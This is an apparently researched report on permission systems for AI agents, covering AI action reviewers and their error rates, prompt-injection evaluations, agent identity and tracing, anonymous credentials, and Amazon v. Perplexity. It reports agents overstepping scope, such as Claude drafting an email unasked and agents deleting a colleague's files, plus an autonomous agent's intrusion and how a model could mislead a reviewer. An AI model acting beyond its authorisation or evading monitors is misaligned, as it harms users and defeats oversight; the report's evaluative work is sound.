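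| Derivation | How the user's input becomes the system's internal policy | None; AI predicts it; AI translates what the user wrote; ordinary code translates it; the system uses it exactly as written |
| Enforcement | How the system detects violations | None; outside tools check; an AI guardrail checks; AI writes checking code for each request; AI writes it once from the policy; ordinary code checks; the user decides each time |

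A single system can use several options at one stage. AC4A, for example, accepts policies in ordinary language or as fixed choices.

Of these 21 systems, twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven state policies in a formal language or with formal methods, and twelve enforce policies deterministically. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement and two combine low effort with formal rules, but none achieves all three aims. Michael and Roesner think a system could achieve all three, and consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest. AC4A lacks a concrete formal basis for its policies, and PRUDENTIA needs the user to make frequent decisions.

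Two of these classifications are debatable. Michael and Roesner treat Progent as a system whose rules the user writes, but its developers also had a language model write the rules, and in that form it comes close to meeting all three aims. The survey also counts asking the user as deterministic enforcement, but people are not that consistent. For example, Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse as a session went on.

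The survey found less variety in commercial products. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents, giving them access to an email account or a folder where the product allowed it. They set tasks under each available permission setting, then tried to withdraw the access. Four of the five agents relied at least partly on approval prompts. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted the user before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an optional AI reviewer, which users could turn on for all the tools in a session but not for only some of them.

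As described earlier, Claude created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. They conclude that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely see or control.

Another way to ask users fewer questions is to predict their answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing these predictions on a study of what influences people's decisions. Prediction could remove many routine questions, but a system that learns from approvals people gave without reading will learn to approve too much.

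*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed for comparing designs like these. Researchers can plug different "permission assistants" into the same agent and test them automatically. Brigham and colleagues built six assistants that involve the user in different ways, and ran them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders (programs that stand in for users).

User input could greatly improve privacy and security. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking an agent for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. AI help could reduce the mental effort of these decisions. But the results also depended on how the responders behaved, including whether they tired of requests for input, and no design was best in every scenario.

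One of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that such a rule did not always fit later cases. Janus used synthetic responders, so it can show how much a given level of fatigue would damage a design, but researchers would have to study real people to learn how tired users actually get.

### How an AI reviewer works

The industry is moving towards AI reviewers. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

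As Anthropic originally described auto mode, an action passes through up to four steps:

1. Ordinary code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, along with edits inside the project folder. These never reach the reviewer.
2. For anything else, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer looks at the action again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.
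4. If the final decision is to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and turns to the user.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and the reviewer never sees text planted in a web page. But the reviewer also lacks facts it may need. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whose job that is.

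OpenAI's design relies more on the sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the agent has the same file and network limits whether a person or the reviewer handles its requests. The reviewer only decides requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval, and the reviewer approved 713 of them. After the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer alternative 4 times and asked the user 3 times. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. That would take about an hour and a half if each decision took about eight seconds, as it did for Yan's participants.

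### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In Anthropic's first tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer interruptions.

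The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend to let it overwrite the code's history.

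Outside evaluators found lower miss rates for deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of several models, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no reviewer at all, so the result is due more to the models than to auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because switching on the Codex reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

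Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those involving prompt injection. They also say that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not guarantee security. It does not review actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request.

All these tests come from the companies that make the reviewers or from evaluators working with them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results from independent tests of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The researchers gave the agents 128 software-maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what the reviewers did when the agents tried to act on something outside the task's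 scope.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved, with scope stated | Blocked, with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

The last two columns show the results after the researchers added a sentence to the user's request and resubmitted the same actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this restriction. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the reviewer blocked the same deletion.

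The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, so the first two columns overstate how often reviewers fail in ordinary work. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known these rules, although a cautious one could have asked.

Stronger models did not fix this problem. When Yang and colleagues substituted a more capable model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions. Claude Code missed 1 of 24 instead of 10, but only because the new model refused to do the second-stage review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. Showing a reviewer the results of earlier tool calls helped only after someone had stated the scope, because a reviewer that can see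 a file belongs to a colleague still needs a rule about colleagues' files.

Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none tried anything out of scope. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users would leave things out.

This weakens the case for replacing written policies with an AI reviewer. Both depend on somebody saying what the agent may do. The reviewer can apply a plain sentence such as "only my own files", whereas a policy engine needs the owner's name in the right field. But even when the scope is stated, the reviewer may approve actions outside it. In one run, the Codex reviewer judged that 30 out-of-scope actions had little authorisation and medium risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A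 deterministic rule would have blocked all 30. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic says that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and that it has put most of its engineering effort into containment.

### Errors per 10,000 actions

The effect of a given error rate depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes N actions and a share h of them are harmful. If the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful actions and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, then

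missed harms = N · h · m, and false alarms = N · (1 − h) · f.

The table compares the results of applying Anthropic's first published rates, m = 17% and f = 0.4%, to 10,000 actions with the results for a person who misses 86.4% of harmful actions, as the testers did. For simplicity, we assume that Anthropic's rates apply to every action.

| Share harmful | Harmful actions | Missed by the reviewer | Missed by the person | Reviewer's false alarms | Share of the reviewer's blocks that are correct |
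|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 40 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 86 | 40 | 68% |

OpenAI's reviewer refused 7 actions in 10,000, which suggests that the first two rows are closer to ordinary use than the third. In those two rows, most of the reviewer's blocks are mistakes, even though it blocks only one harmless action in 250. Users who notice this may learn to override the reviewer, which would bring back approval fatigue in another form. These mistakes matter little when the agent finds another route by itself. They would matter far more at the 12% rate of false blocks that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code on banking and Slack tasks, or about 1,200 false alarms per 10,000 actions.

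Missed harms add up when an organisation uses agents on a large scale. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of those, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let 170 harmful ones through daily. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If an agent tries three routes to the same harmful result and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This is a good reason for auto mode to stop after three refusals in a row.

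The calculation counts all harms equally, although leaking a customer database is clearly worse than deleting a scratch file. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits its experiment only if people review those changes more carefully than the testers did, which is more likely if the AI reviewer or a sandbox has spared them the other 700 requests. For the hotel booking, the user would see no prompts about searches or calendar entries, and one clear question before the assistant spends a nonrefundable $590.

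### An experiment that could settle the matter

No study has yet compared people, AI reviewers and fixed rules on the same actions in real work and counted both kinds of error. Anthropic counted only missed dangers, Yan used a simulated day, Janus used synthetic users, and Yang and colleagues had no human reviewers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that earlier work on how developers set expectations for agents gives limited insight into how they respond to permission requests while the agent works.

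A better experiment would randomly assign several hundred people to one of four arrangements for a month of their own work:

- a prompt for every consequential action
- an AI reviewer that decides alone
- a sandbox and fixed rules, which refuse anything they don't cover
- a sandbox and an AI reviewer, which together send the user no more than a few requests a day

Before each task, participants would write down privately what the agent may and may not do, so the researchers could judge every action by that participant's wishes. The agents would occasionally propose a harmful action, which the software would intercept if anyone approved it. The researchers would count the harmful actions approved, the wanted actions rejected, the tasks completed and the time people spent. They should also vary whether requests appear as commands or in plain language, which would help explain the gap between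 Yan's results and Anthropic's.

The planted actions would have to be rare, because people who see one every hour will start looking for them. But distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards takes about 700 harmful actions in each group, and more if each person sees several. Without planting, if only one action in a thousand were harmful, each group would have to review about 700,000 actions to see that many.

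If people who see only a few clear requests a day catch most of the harmful ones, fatigue and poor wording are the main problems, and designers should ask users only about the decisions that matter. If people still approve most of the harmful ones, there is little case for human approval as a safeguard, and the choice is between AI reviewers and fixed rules. That choice would depend on how many wanted actions the rules refuse and the severity of the harms the reviewer lets through.

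## Does identifying agents make anyone accountable, and what does it cost in privacy?

Some harmful actions will get past any approval prompt or AI reviewer, and somebody then has to answer for them. That takes four steps. Someone must notice the harm, identify the agent, trace it to a person or company, and impose a remedy such as a refund, a ban or a fine. The chance of a remedy is

P(noticed) × P(identified) × P(traced) × P(remedied),

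where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each were 80%, victims would get a remedy in 41% of cases. Identifying every agent perfectly would raise this only to 51%.

### Where accountability breaks down

In the hotel example, the user may never find out that the assistant emailed a passport scan to the "partner hotel". Even if they do, the agent may have had no ID, or an attacker may have copied somebody else's. In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on forgeable IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. People could also lend their IDs or use them to buy things for someone else, as when an adult buys alcohol for a minor.

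Even a genuine agent ID leads only to the operator's records, which may contain a false name. It can also lead to the wrong person. If an assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in an email, its ID leads to the user, and the stranger who wrote the email may remain unknown. An operator may also ignore complaints, and a fraudster, even if identified, may live abroad or have no money to repay.

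A voluntary ID works best when everyone involved wants the problem fixed. Chan and colleagues imagine a shopping and media agent that malfunctions, spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site can block the agent, but it can move on to others. If it carries the same ID everywhere, its operator can see that several complaints concern one agent and shut it down, even if the user never noticed the problem. Scammers have good reason to leave the ID off their agents, so voluntary schemes mainly make well-meaning users easier to find.

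Services could encourage the use of agent IDs by requiring them for risky actions, such as large payments. Encrypted web connections became normal without a central authority enforcing them, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an ID, or a requirement would lock them out. But making IDs easier to get would also make them less useful to sites for identifying who is responsible.

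### Finding an agent's owner without an ID

An agent with no ID may still leave a trace with the vendor that hosts its model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim of a harmful agent can see what the agent did but not whose account it used. The vendor has logs linked to accounts, but it can't see what the agent did elsewhere.

A 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it can be to trace an agent to its vendor. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own model evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic. The companies established the source only when their investigations connected.

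Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this connection without registering agents in advance:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts marker text where the agent will read it, perhaps in a reply to the agent's message, and notes the time.
3. It asks model vendors to search their logs for the marker within a narrow period.
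4. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the account holder, or disclose their details through a legal process.

The simpler kind of marker is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. It suits operators who aren't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in conversations and in hacking exercises. Some codes on web pages never reached the model because ordinary text-extraction software had removed them.

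The other kind is a combination of ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood and way of framing a request. A classifier looks for these features in the vendor's logs. A single feature, such as an angry caller, appears in many conversations, so the authorised body secretly picks several at random. Choosing 5 of the 30 features used for conversations gives 142,506 combinations. The vendor reports a match if it finds enough of the chosen features in one session.

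| Setting | Features required | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator tried to hide | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The fourth column gives the worse result from two tests. Conversations did much better in a separate test with nine planted features, where the vendor still found 84.7%. Hiding also made the agent less useful to the operator, reducing the share it solved in one set of hacking exercises from 39% to 17%.

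False matches are a serious problem at a large vendor. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a 1.5% false-match rate would wrongly flag about 150 of them. Requiring a match on 6 of 9 features reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but the search found only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for the vendor to review before anyone acts. Repeating the search with new features should shorten the list, unless the same talkative customers keep matching by chance.

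These tests used synthetic conversations, public web pages and purpose-built exercises, so the method could perform differently on a vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier. The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model privately.

Unlike an ID, this method reveals nothing to the sites an agent visits in ordinary use. But it requires vendors to keep searchable records of what their customers' agents read. A government could plant a marker on a page about a protest and ask vendors who had visited it. Chocron and colleagues want only authorised parties to make requests, with a record that auditors can check, but that protects users only if whoever authorises the requests is willing to refuse a government.

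### What an agent's requests reveal

Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told their agent. They might have asked for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all of this, but a detailed payment mandate, or a record of authority passed between agents, could disclose much of it. The same details help settle disputes, so better evidence of what a user authorised often means less privacy.

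The risk grows when different services can link their records. Suppose a travel assistant shows the same ID to a hotel, a clinic and a recruiter. They could combine their records about the user without knowing the user's name, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Chan and colleagues add that companies or political groups could then try to influence a particular person's agent. Services might also rank users by their histories and unfairly refuse some.

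One safeguard, as in the Personal Agent Protocol, is to give each site a different pseudonym for the same user. An operator with a secret key s could calculate

pseudonym = HMAC(s, user and site),

using the one-way function described earlier for macaroons. As with Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, the hotel could block one customer, but the clinic would see an unrelated string. The operator can still link everything, and so can the sites if the user gives both the same email address or card number.

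### How Privacy Pass works

A site often needs to know only that a visitor has passed some check. Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, lets visitors prove this without revealing even a pseudonym. It was originally designed to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from Cloudflare's repeated CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the protocol could limit agents' requests. An AI platform might let each logged-in user obtain 100 tokens an hour, and a site would accept one token per request.

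The tokens depend on blind signatures, which let an issuer sign something it can't see. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The user's software picks a random string t and a random number r, and sends the issuer

b = H(t) · rᵉ mod n,

where H is a hash function and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Multiplying by rᵉ hides H(t). The issuer signs b by raising it to the power d, which gives H(t)ᵈ · r mod n. The software removes r and keeps the signature H(t)ᵈ.

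The user later shows a website t and the signature. The site can check the signature with the issuer's public numbers, and it rejects any t it has seen before. Because the issuer never saw t, it can't tell whose token the site received, even if the two compare records.

Privacy Pass is already widely used. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports billions of tokens a day on the company's network, mainly for services that hide users' internet addresses. But a site that detects an attack can refuse only the current request. The attacker can keep using tokens they already have, because nobody can tell which tokens are theirs.

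### PACT

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), the proposed protocol mentioned earlier, would address this weakness. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with its browser partners and Shopify. Mozilla (2026) describes a design in which companies that already know a user vouch for them elsewhere. For the hotel booking, it might work like this:

1. The user pays for a VPN, and the VPN company gives their browser some endorsements. PACT calls such a company an Anchor.
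2. The browser gives the hotel's site an endorsement in exchange for a credential. The hotel learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
3. The credential contains a hidden counter. On each visit, the hotel learns only whether the counter is high enough. It can raise or lower the counter without seeing the value.
4. If the visitor misbehaves, the hotel lowers the counter or refuses to return an updated credential.

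Many sites can share a service that manages these credentials, so bad behaviour at one would reduce access at all of them. An agent can carry its user's credential, or its operator can become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Under a related internet draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a user can lose access because of what their agent did, although the site never learns who the user is.

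When the Anchor is hidden, the hotel can't give more initial access to visitors with strong endorsements, because that would reveal something about where the endorsements came from. It has to give everyone the same initial access, based on the weakest Anchor it accepts.

*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (The Next Web) reported that the partners had given no timeline for deploying PACT. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed at the end of July that sites could not yet use it. Mozilla says the system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

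### Which remedies remain without a name?

The only remedy PACT allows against an individual is to reduce or withdraw access. The hotel does this by changing the visitor's credential, which it can do only while the visitor is presenting it. If a customer tests stolen card numbers and the bank reports the fraud a week later, the hotel can't find the credential, because it can't link one visit to another. PACT therefore works much better against abuse that a site can detect immediately, such as thousands of rapid requests, than against fraud discovered later.

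Rescorla and Barnes (2026) accept a similar limit in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Under their proposal, a site could cap each bot's requests or require proof that its operator meets certain conditions, but it generally could not block a particular bot or audit its behaviour. They chose this limit deliberately, because a site that can't distinguish individual bots can't easily discriminate against them. They also warn that an abuser can obtain several credentials where registration is easy.

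| | What the site learns | Block one user | Act on harm found later | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass token | The visitor passed a check | Only the current request | No | No |
| PACT credential | The visitor is in good standing | Yes, during a visit | No | No |
| Per-site pseudonym | The same account has returned | Yes, until the user opens another account | Yes, by blocking the account | Only if the operator discloses who the user is |
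| Full identification | The person's name | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person can be reached and can pay |

The table shows what the credential alone makes possible. A guest who pays for a room usually gives a name and card number anyway, so an anonymous credential mainly protects people who are searching or comparing prices. A reasonable arrangement would let agents search with anonymous credentials, hold accounts under a pseudonym, and link a name to a payment. If the operator or bank holds that name, as in the identity binding described earlier, the user's privacy depends on that company's security and on the legal test for disclosing it.

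Anonymous proofs carry a different risk, which Cloudflare acknowledges. Once sites can ask for proof of one property, they can ask for others. If sites required proof of an approved device, they would exclude people with older devices, even though nobody would learn those people's names. Mozilla objects to Apple's existing token system because it ties access to hardware from a few manufacturers. PACT lets sites choose among many Anchors, but if most sites accept the same few, people without accounts at those companies will face the CAPTCHAs and login pages that PACT was meant to replace.

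### Evidence that IDs reduce harm

Chan and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases. Chocron and colleagues tested whether a search finds the right session, but did not test whether tracing prevents harm. A booking platform could supply better evidence by requiring agent IDs at a randomly chosen half of its hotels. It would then compare the two groups of hotels on fraud losses, the share of cases that ended in a refund or a ban, and the time from complaint to shutdown. It should also count false accusations and honest customers turned away.

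The trial would have to be large. If 10 in every 10,000 bookings were fraudulent, detecting a fall to 8 by the usual statistical standards would take about 350,000 bookings in each half of the trial, and more if fraud clustered at certain hotels. The platform would also need to check whether fraudsters had moved to hotels that didn't require IDs, because that would make the requirement look effective without reducing total harm.

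Investigators should record which evidence solved each case. If payment records or internet addresses had already identified the culprit, the ID added little. A third group of hotels could accept anonymous credentials with request limits. If fraud fell as much there as at the hotels requiring IDs, the platform could get the same protection without collecting a history of each customer's agent.

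## Who has the last word on access, the user or the website?

A website may refuse all agents, including those with a verified ID and a valid delegation credential. For example, a customer may authorise an agent to book a room at a hotel that doesn't let any program make bookings. Identity standards can convey both decisions accurately, but they don't settle which should prevail. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has led to the first US federal appeal ruling on the question. In the weeks after the ruling, several large sites refused access to agents.

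### The case for a right to delegate

Nobody disputes that a customer may visit a shop's website, compare prices and buy something. Software has always helped with this. A browser fetches pages, a password manager fills in the login form, and a screen reader reads the text aloud to a blind customer. Perplexity puts AI agents in the same category. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, the company calls them "agents of the user", distinct from crawlers and scrapers. It believes an agent acting with the user's permission shouldn't be treated as violating Amazon's terms.

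If the user has the last word, a hotel has no more reason to object to a guest's software than to a guest's secretary. The guest chooses the room, pays for it and owes any cancellation fee, so a hotel that refuses the software also refuses the guest. Meta made this argument when sites blocked its Muse agent, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026). A guest who finds booking forms hard to use may not return to book by hand.

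Competition is another argument for the user's side. Amazon demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025. A shop that can refuse all outside agents can make its own the only one that works on its site, and it has little reason to design that agent to tell customers when another shop is cheaper.

The argument gets weaker when a tool changes the scale of what a person can do. Someone might hold two hotel rooms while deciding, but an agent could hold fifty and cancel forty-nine. That would justify a limit on bookings more than a ban on agents. A harder problem is that customers often have only conditional permission to use a site themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Amazon maintains that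 its customers have agreed to them.

### The case for letting sites refuse

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps. In a statement reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*, it argues that apps offering to buy things for customers should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app lists the restaurant in its own marketplace, whereas an assistant in a customer's browser is more like a friend who collects the meal.

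Security is a stronger reason, especially for banks. If planted text causes an agent logged in as the customer to transfer money, the bank has to investigate and may have to refund the loss, even though it didn't choose or configure the agent. If customers' agents routinely log in from data centres, the bank will also find it harder to spot a thief's program doing the same.

Sites face other problems too, including nearly all of the 14 on Cloudflare's list, as Rijo reported. Some of the harm is lost business. Neely describes companies that spent twenty years building a direct relationship with customers and don't want an intermediary answering the questions, keeping the data and taking a cut. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, complains that forecasts of agent shopping overlook what happens to businesses built on the current web.

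These reasons deserve different weight. A bank that refuses agents protects its customers' money as well as its own. A shop that worries about customers seeing fewer recommendations is protecting a way of selling, and a customer who arrives with a fixed shopping list does not wrong the shop. A legal right to refuse would cover both, regardless of the reason. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that server operators need a power to exclude to fend off hostile attacks, but that they will overclaim whatever power the law gives them.

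### How *Amazon v. Perplexity* began

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how it works:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
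2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction on the page, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly.

Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called "bullying". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

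In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

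On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found Amazon likely to win, because Amazon had not authorised the Assistant and a customer's permission could not substitute for Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from using any accounts for that purpose. The order also required Perplexity to delete customer data its agent had collected in password-protected areas.

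The order had little practical effect. The district court had suspended it by 2 April, at the direction of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla supported Perplexity in the appeal. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

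At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker said Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### Why the appeal court sided with Perplexity

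On 4 August 2026, the three judges vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on the meaning of the word "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

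The judges then concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers had not communicated directly with Amazon's, and Perplexity had not used the Assistant as its instrument, because the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that was not enough to count as entry. The California law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and they again identified that person as the user.

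The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties. If Perplexity were breaking that law, customers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this.

The opinion is more persuasive about the user than about Perplexity. A customer who asks for "a cheap black umbrella" sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers pick most of the clicks. Two parties can cause the same entry, and the court only briefly explained why Perplexity isn't one of them. The rule of lenity is a better reason for that conclusion, since the alternative could have made ordinary shoppers criminals.

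Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to convince the judges. They considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury, and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. Amazon had offered only limited evidence of cybersecurity risk. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

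### The Facebook precedent

Ten years earlier, the same appeal court had decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* the other way. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it triggered promotional messages through Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that this broke the CFAA. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that person from the building despite the friend's permission.

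Judge Chesney's ruling follows the same logic. The appeal judges did not, pointing out that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization and that the earlier court had assumed, without analysing the point, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), by contrast, a district court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that extension, but in both cases the company's own servers never contact the site, which the appeal judges treated as decisive.

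*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, and the cases differ only narrowly. In both, users allowed the access and the site refused it. After the appeal court's decision, a company's liability under the hacking laws depends heavily on which computer sends the request.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its petition. The court refused on 10 September. The case now returns to the district court, which has not yet reached a final judgment.

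### What sites can still do in court

The judges wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor and Ropes & Gray note that the ruling leaves open contract and tort (civil wrong) claims.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a data company, shows how much these other claims can matter. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction that kept hiQ off LinkedIn's site.

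Amazon's position is more awkward, because it relies on terms that its customers accepted. It could sue those customers or close their accounts, but it would lose sales either way. It could instead argue that Perplexity interferes with those contracts, or claim trespass to chattels, which means interference with someone's movable property, such as a server. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court limited that claim to interference that damages the computer or impairs its functioning. A shopper's assistant loading a few pages would probably do neither.

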